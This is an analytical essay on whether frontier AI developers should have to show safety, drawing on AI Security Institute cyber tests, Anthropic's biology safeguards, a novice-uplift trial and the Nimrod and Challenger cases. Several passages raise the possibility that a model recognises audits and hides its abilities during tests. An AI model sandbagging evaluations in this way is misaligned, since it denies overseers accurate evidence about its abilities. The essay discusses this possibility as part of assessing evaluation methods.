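The institute then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of completed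 runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

A claim about GPT-5.6 Sol alone may still be true, but a developer could not reuse it for the next model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Suppose a developer shows that its current model can handle only tasks a third as long as the dangerous ones. New models would close that gap in just over a year at the slower rate, and in about seven and a half months at the faster one.

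The result also shows that danger is much easier to establish than safety. Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to conclude, with the same 95 per cent confidence as before, that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into that network at least 78 per cent of the time. Twelve failures would have been almost no evidence about whether another attacker, with better tools or more patience, could have got it to succeed. Before Astra's release, the evidence was inconclusive, and OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" its own Critical threshold for cyber ability. The institute's tests are evidence that both newer models are above that threshold.

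This result does not show that the public versions are unsafe. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm. It now has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using an ability the model certainly has, even though those people will be looking for ways around them.

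### The biology safeguards and the trials since

The evidence on biology has been less clear-cut. Anthropic's old policy required stricter safeguards for any model that the company could not show to be below its weapons threshold. Anthropic concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but warned that later models might. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stricter safeguards, but applied them anyway.

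Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company adopted for Opus 4. AI filters called classifiers read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. These include limits on how fast data can leave its servers, because a thief would have to copy out very large files. The company reserved the right to relax the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold that requires them.

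Anthropic had a duty to show safety at the time, and inconclusive evidence did not stop it from releasing Opus 4. The company could no longer argue that the model was unable to give dangerous help, so it argued that its safeguards would keep that help from reaching the wrong people. A duty to show safety becomes a ban only if every argument for safety fails. But the evidence for the new argument was limited too. Anthropic said its tests suggested that it could "substantially reduce" the success of attempts to get round the safeguards. That is an improvement over having no filters, but it does not set an upper limit on how often the filters fail.

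Researchers can directly test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, but few had tried. Most earlier studies had people write plans or look up information, and the few that involved laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block content about dangerous biology.

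The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their only instruction was safety training and four hours on how to use AI. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

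| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) | 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) |
| Completion rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4 per cent | 18.8 per cent |
| Completion rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0 per cent | 12.0 per cent |
| Succeeded in growing cells | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, but they found some signs that AI helped. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Assembling DNA went badly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

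The headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

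Whether that range is conclusive depends on the acceptance criterion. If a regulator had ruled that a model must not triple a novice's chance of success, the estimate would support a favourable finding for the models of mid-2025, at least for novices working on tasks like these. If the limit had been a 50% increase, the same estimate would be inconclusive. When people complain that the science cannot deliver an answer, the problem is sometimes that nobody has set a criterion.

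Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The real task would be harder in that it requires buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do. But participants were also inexperienced users of AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic and its competitors had better models than those tested.

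In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The doubt was now about a higher threshold, for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged the model to be below this threshold, "with some uncertainty".

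Two months later, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by giving it to teams of experts with 16 hours to work on a difficult project, in one case involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without a model, compared with 8.4 days to produce the reports made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with this conclusion but wants to know what score would have led to the opposite one, and doubts that this kind of exercise would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

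Fixing a pass mark in advance would address the first complaint but not the second, because a test built around the weaknesses of today's models may miss how a later model overcomes them.

### How sure an assessor has to be

Supporters of a duty to show safety reply that "safe enough" does not require proof that failure is impossible. If the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 successful tests may be enough. But supporters still have to specify how much doubt an assessor may accept about the argument that connects the tests to the safety claim.

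John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical software, proposes a standard that doesn't need an overall number. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, he argues that assessors should accept a case when they have dealt with every doubt and objection, or "defeater", so thoroughly that they cannot imagine new information that would change their minds. Reviewers can then show that a case is unfinished by naming a defeater it hasn't answered.

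Rushby's test is demanding for AI. Anyone who relies on a model's good behaviour in audits has to deal with the possibility that the model recognised them, and Anthropic's figures do not rule out that defeater. In the September system card, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A case for "very low" would have failed Rushby's test if its reviewers could have imagined such incidents beforehand. How strict the test is also depends on the reviewers, because those who know little about how models fail will run out of objections sooner.

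Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence instead. An assessor assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the numbers into a figure for the top claim. This appeals to regulators because they can set a pass mark. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that the inventors usually supported a method with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past cases. They showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should recommend them for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

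A formula for combining confidence in separate claims can overstate the confidence an argument deserves. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and a method averages an assessor's confidence in them. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure of nine and 10 per cent sure of the last, the average is about 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten are true is at most 10 per cent.

Multiplying the figures avoids that mistake, but the result is very sensitive to small differences in judgement. Ten independent claims held with 95 per cent confidence give about 60 per cent confidence in the whole case, while ten at 99 per cent give about 90 per cent. Few people can tell whether they are 95 or 99 per cent sure that a test brought out a model's full ability, so they cannot tell whether to be 60 or 90 per cent confident in their case. The calculation is still useful for finding the claim that most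 needs better evidence. Using it as a pass mark would encourage developers to adjust their estimates until the total passed.

### Claims narrow enough to support

Developers can also narrow the claim by limiting a model's uses, its users or the length of its approval. If testers try 3,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time, at most about 1 in 1,000 attempts at serious misuse should succeed. If the model is open to everyone and people make 100,000 such attempts in a year, up to 100 could succeed. If the developer instead admits a thousand vetted customers for three months, and they make ten attempts between them, the chance that any succeeds is at most about 1 per cent. The same evidence about the safeguards therefore supports a much stronger claim about the total risk in the second case.

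The figures rely on the assumption that attempts in each setting resemble the tests. The narrower claim also needs new assumptions, such as that the vetting works and that customers do not share their accounts. Still, companies already release models this way. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone but has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted people and organisations.

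A time limit on approval helps with claims that are likely to stop being true. An approval that lapses after three months forces the developer to check whether users have found better tools or new tricks, and whether its test results still support the same conclusions. The limit doesn't help if somebody steals the weights before the approval lapses, so the developer needs a separate argument about security.

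These limits have drawbacks, since a model that only a thousand customers can use does less good than one open to everybody, and its developer may lose money on it. But they mean a duty to show safety would not keep every strong model out of use. It would most restrict wide releases of models whose dangerous abilities are established or in doubt.

A rule requiring a finding of safety would most affect developers who publish their models' weights. They cannot choose their users, withdraw the model after three months, or stop anyone from removing the safeguards, so their safety case has to rest almost entirely on what the model cannot do. No honest assessor could make that case for a model with the abilities that the AI Security Institute found in December, so the rule would in practice forbid publishing its weights.

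## Whether requiring a favourable finding biases the investigation

Even when the evidence could settle whether a system is safe, the people collecting it may look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they need. Holden Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic, though he did not think it had led to any unreasonable judgement. In Britain, a military safety case did contain a false conclusion, and 14 people died.

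### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no extinguishers. Everyone on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying hot air. If so, every part probably worked as its designers intended, and the danger came from how the parts were arranged. A careful study of the aircraft could have uncovered that danger.

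BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of a Nimrod safety case from 2001, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team completed the third in 2005, the year before the aircraft was lost. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and wrote that proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

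The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for the people who now prepare these documents, lists some of the mistakes.

| Claim in the safety case | The facts |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
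| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

At one leak per million flying hours, nearly 3,000 aircraft would have had to fly day and night to produce a leak a fortnight. All four mistakes made the Nimrod look safer than it was. An inquiry into a crash concentrates on mistakes that hid the danger, so the list may exaggerate how one-sided the whole document was. But the people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected the claims about the duct and the leaks. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety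 case and very few people there knew it existed.

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case saw little reason to ask whether the aircraft was safe. Nimrods had flown for 30 years and almost everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", so the writers thought they were documenting something they already knew.

BAE handed over its work in 2004 with 40 per cent of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which probably destroyed XV230, was marked both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's staff deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from their customer, the ministry, and gave the impression that the work could be signed off. The ministry's team signed it off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading any of them. The ministry's team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated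 H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. In his view, military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and their authors argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness said that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was itself adequate.

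It is less clear that the need for a favourable finding caused the Nimrod failure. The fleet was already in service, so the people writing the safety case were not trying to win permission for a first flight. They would have been just as complacent under a rule that required only an investigation. BAE's records also showed that much of the work was unfinished. A duty to investigate is supposed to produce this kind of candid result, but nobody acted on it. A rule that grounded aircraft with an open catastrophic hazard might have saved XV230. It might also have led the ministry's team to close hazard H73 on paper sooner, since the team was willing to call it tolerable even without such a rule.

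### From "safety cases" to "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep the method but rename the documents "Risk Cases", to make clear they were "about managing risk, not assuming safety". John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, had suggested to him that whoever writes a case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where they are not. An author who has to show that "the system is safe" has no natural place to record a hazard that still needs work.

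He also wanted the cases to be short and easy to understand. The armed forces or their regulator would write them, with help from aircrew and mechanics, instead of paying manufacturers and consultants by the page. In his 2017 speech he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, so critics who cite Nimrod as a reason to abolish them go further than he did.

The ministry did not adopt the new name. The Military Aviation Authority still requires an "Air System Safety Case", and it warns authors about the Nimrod mistakes in a separate chapter. A new name alone would probably have changed little. Changing the authors matters more, but is harder to copy in AI. Aircrew have a personal interest in finding what is wrong with their aircraft, whereas the AI company staff who know a model best often have a financial interest in its release.

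Clymer and colleagues use the same name for an argument that outsiders write against a system, but "counter-case" is clearer.

### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks the task of making that argument exposes anyone who takes it on to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She gave the same warning in testimony about offshore drilling, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

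A 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how the bias can arise without any pressure. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and proposed sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. They grew more confident each time Wason told them that a set followed the rule. The rule was "numbers in ascending order", and only a set that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 9, could have shown them their mistake.

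An engineer who has to show that a duct cannot start a fire may do the same, looking up the insulation and recording that it exists. Leveson would give that engineer the opposite job of looking for ways the system could be unsafe. In her testimony she recommends HAZOP, a method in which a team takes each part of a process in turn and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow were too high, too low or reversed. For the Nimrod, the team would ask where fuel would go if a tank overflowed. Leveson also wants engineers to begin early, since safety "cannot be argued in after the fact".

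Safety engineers argued about this question on a mailing list in 2014. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, White (2014), who had written several safety cases, accepted that an author starts out intending to argue that a system is safe, but replied that the author can claim only what the evidence supports. This is a good answer to the charge that authors make unsupported claims, but a weaker one to the charge that they leave things out, because every claim in a safety case can be true even if its author never considered the hazard that causes the accident.

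Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, raised two other objections. He pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014) that many systems turn out to be safe even though the arguments for their safety are badly flawed. He also asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin, 2014) why confirmation bias had not crippled US civil aviation. The US regulator lets approved experts, some of them employees of the manufacturer, accept technical work on its behalf. Leveson had herself recommended this arrangement as a possible model for offshore drilling. Ladkin's question became easier to answer after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when a congressional inquiry criticised how Boeing employees had carried out this role.

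Leveson's proposal also leaves the final decision open. If a team looks for danger and finds none, somebody still has to argue from that result that the remaining risk is acceptable, although the argument should be better than one that started from the conclusion. A team can therefore look for danger even when there is a duty to show safety, as long as that duty applies to the decision and not to what the team looks for.

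### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson's review of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011, revised 2014) is the fullest reply to Leveson. He spent ten years at the HSE regulating the North Sea after Piper Alpha and later helped design Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending a system he had helped build.

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. The HSE figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when the requirement took effect, and neither side has the comparison it needs.

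He accepts Leveson's warning about confirmation bias and says it is why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on regulators to challenge what operators write. He thinks she gives too much attention to Nimrod, a badly flawed version of the method, and too little to the role of a capable regulator. Fixed rules do not avoid the problem either, since a regulator who tells companies to follow a list in effect promises that following it will keep them safe.

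In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), part of the mailing-list exchange, Leveson gave a reason to doubt review as a remedy: "Review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate." Her point applies to AI, where nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Reviewers cannot supply evidence that does not exist, but they can notice that it is missing and refuse to accept the claim. Review can therefore prevent an unjustified approval even when it cannot reveal whether the system is safe. A more serious danger is that reviewers who spend months reading a developer's argument come to share the developer's assumptions, a worry that other members of the list attributed to Leveson.

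Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about which industries to copy. Leveson admires the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Before then the navy had lost a submarine every two or three years on average, and it has not lost one certified under the programme. Wilkinson replies that the navy can write detailed rules because it runs the whole fleet, which has only a few designs, but that such rules would not suit oil platforms, which differ in design, equipment and ownership. Frontier AI has few developers, but its designs change faster than those of submarines or platforms, so detailed rules would go out of date sooner.

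### How little is known about whether safety cases work

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on Britain's offshore regime for the HSE. In the passages Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had examined their operations in a structured way. Opinions were more mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered people's perceptions, and an engineer who has spent a year on a safety case may overrate its value.

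Most later evidence has the same weakness. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) discuss a 2017 study for NASA on whether safety cases work. The study relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider reports on large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". They call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and the worry about confirmation bias credible. Their admission is more persuasive because all three work on safety cases for a living. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), even practitioners' opinions had received little study.

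Counting accidents would take too long. If disasters happen at random at a steady average rate, the chance of none in t years is:

e^(−rate × t)

Suppose an industry without safety cases would have one disaster every 20 years on average, and that safety cases halve the rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 61 per cent with safety cases and 37 per cent without them. Such a record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if safety cases work, which makes it weak evidence that they do. For the ratio to reach 20 to 1, the industry would need about 120 years without a disaster, and by then it would have changed so much that nobody could attribute the record to safety cases alone.

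Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to study the steps by which a safety case is supposed to help, such as whether writing one changes how engineers understand a hazard. They would also compare safety cases with rival methods, because the money could be spent on something else. In one example, engineers could write a structured argument, keep a detailed log of hazards, or follow the aviation industry's software standard. The authors think it plausible that a more rigorous argument would add very little for a conventional aircraft's brakes but would reduce accidents for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself on the ground. If they are right, safety cases should be most useful for unfamiliar technology, which would favour using them for AI. Nobody had tested this prediction when they wrote.

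### Challenger and Columbia

Leveson's critics and supporters mostly discuss what goes wrong when engineers have to show that a system is safe, but NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers were in effect required to show that a shuttle was dangerous.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a telephone conference with NASA. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA officials attacked the recommendation. The evidence was patchy, since gas had also got past a seal on a warm day, and the engineers could not calculate how much the cold would worsen the leaks. Thiokol's managers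 asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the meeting had required them to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal flight review. The commission also found that better evidence had been available. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would be less than 1 in 200.

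In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan judges the managers less harshly. In her account, they believed they were holding Thiokol to NASA's usual standards for a technical argument, and years of accepting damaged seals had made the damage seem normal. If she is right, the case is more worrying for anyone designing a rule, because conscientious people making an ordinary demand for good data can end up counting missing data in favour of going ahead.

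Columbia's engineers had even less chance to gather evidence. During the shuttle's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary, although the engineers needed the pictures to show this. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The accident investigation board concluded that the engineers had been required to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

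Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a former HSE specialist who advised Haddon-Cave's inquiry, lists causes common to the Nimrod and Columbia disasters, including optimism bred by past success and a growing tolerance of departures from the rules. These problems arose whether people had to prove safety or danger, but they affected the safety assessments differently. The team preparing the Nimrod safety case had to produce a favourable document, so they wrote down reassuring claims without checking them. NASA's managers could proceed unless somebody proved danger, so they had little reason to seek information that might prove it.

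Delaying Challenger until the weather warmed up would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, which favours putting the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. But NASA's launch reviews already did this by requiring contractors to show that the shuttle was ready. The burden shifted to the people with doubts when they raised them late, after people had begun to treat the launch as settled. An AI developer could make the same mistake after approving a model if staff who report a new danger have to prove it before anyone will reopen the decision.

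### Procedures against bias

A rule can require developers to record the doubts about each claim and act on them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that safety case authors explicitly identify defeaters and counter-evidence as they build the argument, so that reviewers do not have to find them in a finished document.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a beginner break into a company's network. Under a procedure of this kind, anyone on the project could enter a defeater in a register, such as "the model recognised the test and held back". The author would then state what evidence would settle the doubt, and collect that evidence. Someone other than the author would mark the defeater as answered, accepted or open. "Accepted" would mean that the doubt remains and a named official has agreed to tolerate it. The rule would also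 have to specify what an open defeater prevents, which might be any release or only release to the general public. BAE had a list with an "Open" column, but an entry there did not stop anything.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose that 80 per cent of models like the one being assessed are safe, and that a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 80 per cent of the time by hiding its ability, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 80 to only 83 per cent. In a written safety case, that pass would look as good as one from a test that dangerous models nearly always fail.

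A counter-case goes further, because a second team has to build the best argument that the system is unsafe. A red team may find a way past a filter and leave others to decide whether it matters, but the second team has to connect that weakness to a serious harm. The developer then has to answer the second team before the decision-maker reads both arguments. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also holds that authors need to understand why a system may be unsafe, though he puts this work inside the safety case itself. Using one team for both arguments would cost less, but that team would have to argue against its own conclusion.

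A counter-case could also lead decision-makers to repeat NASA's mistake. If the second team has only a few weeks and limited access, it may fail to make a convincing argument, and decision-makers may take that failure as proof of safety. The rule should therefore state that a weak counter-case does not excuse a weak safety case, and that the developer's case still fails if the evidence is inconclusive.

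Separating authors from challengers helps only if the challengers examine the safety case. QinetiQ was formally independent but signed without reading. The Military Aviation Authority, drawing on an article by Kelly, warns that organisations often train people to write safety cases but neglect the different skill of criticising them. A regulator could require challengers to publish their questions and the answers they received, which would at least show whether they had asked any.

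There is little direct evidence that any of these procedures work. *Assurance Case Guidance*, from the British professional body the Safety-Critical Systems Club, has a chapter of advice on avoiding bias but doesn't test that advice. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation that authors use affects the structure of their arguments, which is a narrower question than whether they miss fewer hazards.

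Psychologists have found some support for the underlying idea. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Students tended to rate the study they agreed with as better, and asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help. The bias shrank when the experimenters asked them to consider whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite. This supports giving people a specific task instead of a general instruction to be objective, although the students were only reading two short studies and, unlike AI developers, had no product to launch.

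A regulator could get more relevant evidence by planting known errors in practice safety cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers with only the safety case catch 8 of 20 errors, and a similar group that also has a counter-case catches 15, that would be a reason to require counter-cases. The trial would take weeks, whereas comparing accident rates could take a century. The trial would not measure how well reviewers find errors that nobody thought to plant.

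## Whether a duty to investigate changes what is done

Even an accurate investigation may change nothing. BAE's records showed that its work on the Nimrod's hazards was unfinished, and the RAF went on flying the aircraft. A law that required AI developers only to investigate and report would not make people safer unless developers, or somebody with power over them, acted on the findings. For more than fifty years, US government agencies have had to study the environmental effects of dams, railways and other projects, which gives some evidence of how often people act on such findings.

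### Obligations of conduct and of result

French lawyers distinguish an obligation to take proper care from an obligation to achieve an outcome, as the jurist René Demogue set out in 1925. A doctor owes a patient careful treatment but not a cure, while a carrier owes its passengers a safe arrival. The two obligations differ in what an injured person has to prove. A patient who stays ill has to show that the doctor was careless, whereas a passenger has to show only the injury. The carrier then pays unless it proves that the injury had an outside cause it could not have prevented.

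A duty to investigate is an obligation of conduct. A duty to show safety is harder to classify, because the developer does not promise that nothing will go wrong, but it may not proceed if the evidence falls short, however carefully it has worked.

The International Court of Justice applied the distinction in 2010, after Argentina complained about pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river. The judges held that Uruguay had to act diligently to prevent pollution but did not have to guarantee its absence. They also held that a state must assess a project's environmental impact if the project might cause significant harm across a border, though each state may decide what the assessment contains. Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina before authorising the mills, but Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation broke the rules on pollution. The court decided that declaring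 Uruguay's breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

An obligation of conduct can be more demanding than that. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the same court considered the national plans that the Paris Agreement requires. States have an obligation of result to prepare and submit a plan, and an obligation of conduct to take measures to carry it out. The court added that the plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, so submitting just any plan is not enough, and it called the required standard of care stringent. A legislature could treat AI risk reports the same way, by requiring every developer to publish one and letting a court or regulator judge the quality of the work behind it.

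### A law that requires only a process

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, imposes only a duty to investigate. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. The Act then lets the agency choose any alternative, including the most harmful.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had approved a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, and a lower court had ruled that its environmental impact statement must include a complete plan for reducing the harm, including to a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully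 have decided, after studying the effects properly, that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd.

Stevens still expected the Act to influence decisions. Officials would learn about the harm before they committed themselves, and the public and other authorities would have a chance to respond. State and county governments, for example, controlled some of the measures that would have protected the deer. The developers faced years of opposition on several grounds and never built the resort.

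How much an agency investigates depends partly on how closely courts check its work. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written a 3,600-page environmental impact statement, but a lower court overturned the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how far an inquiry should go. He added that a gap in the statement is no reason to cancel an approval unless filling it might have changed the agency's decision.

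An AI developer with the same freedom could leave out the danger it least wanted to study. But close checking is slow. Federal impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and critics of the Act blame this partly on agencies' efforts to make the statements withstand lawsuits. A duty to investigate can therefore delay a project as long as an approval rule would, even though nobody decides whether the project is acceptable.

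### One dam under two laws

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows the difference between a duty to investigate and a ban on an outcome, because opponents used both against it. In early 1972 a court stopped work because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency building the dam, had not written an adequate environmental statement. The TVA wrote one, and in late 1973 the court let work resume.

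That year a biologist found the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. Congress also passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ordered the agency to stop, by six votes to three, although the dam was nearly finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. The majority held that the Act did not allow the fish's survival to be weighed against the money.

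The duty to investigate had delayed the Tellico dam by less than two years, and the ban on harming the species seemed to have ended it. But Congress then created a committee with power to grant exemptions. When the committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, partly because it was a poor investment, Congress exempted it anyway in a spending bill. The TVA filled the reservoir in November 1979. The fish survived in other rivers. A strict rule lasts only as long as legislators are willing to accept its consequences, and the same would be true of an AI law that stopped a popular product.

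Since then the Endangered Species Act has rarely stopped a project. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 consultations from 2008 to 2015 in which federal agencies asked the Fish and Wildlife Service how a project would affect protected species. In those consultations, the service never stopped or extensively altered a project by finding that it would jeopardise a species. This may be because agencies changed their plans in advance, knowing the service could object, or because the service was reluctant to object.

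### What studies of reporting have found

Researchers have difficulty measuring whether environmental assessments change projects, because they can seldom find similar projects that nobody assessed. Instead, they mostly ask the people involved. Christopher Wood and Carys Jones did this for 40 British planning decisions in the 1990s and found that an assessment seldom changed whether a project went ahead, though it often helped planners modify it or set conditions. In 2007 they and two colleagues reviewed the wider literature and again judged the influence on decisions modest.

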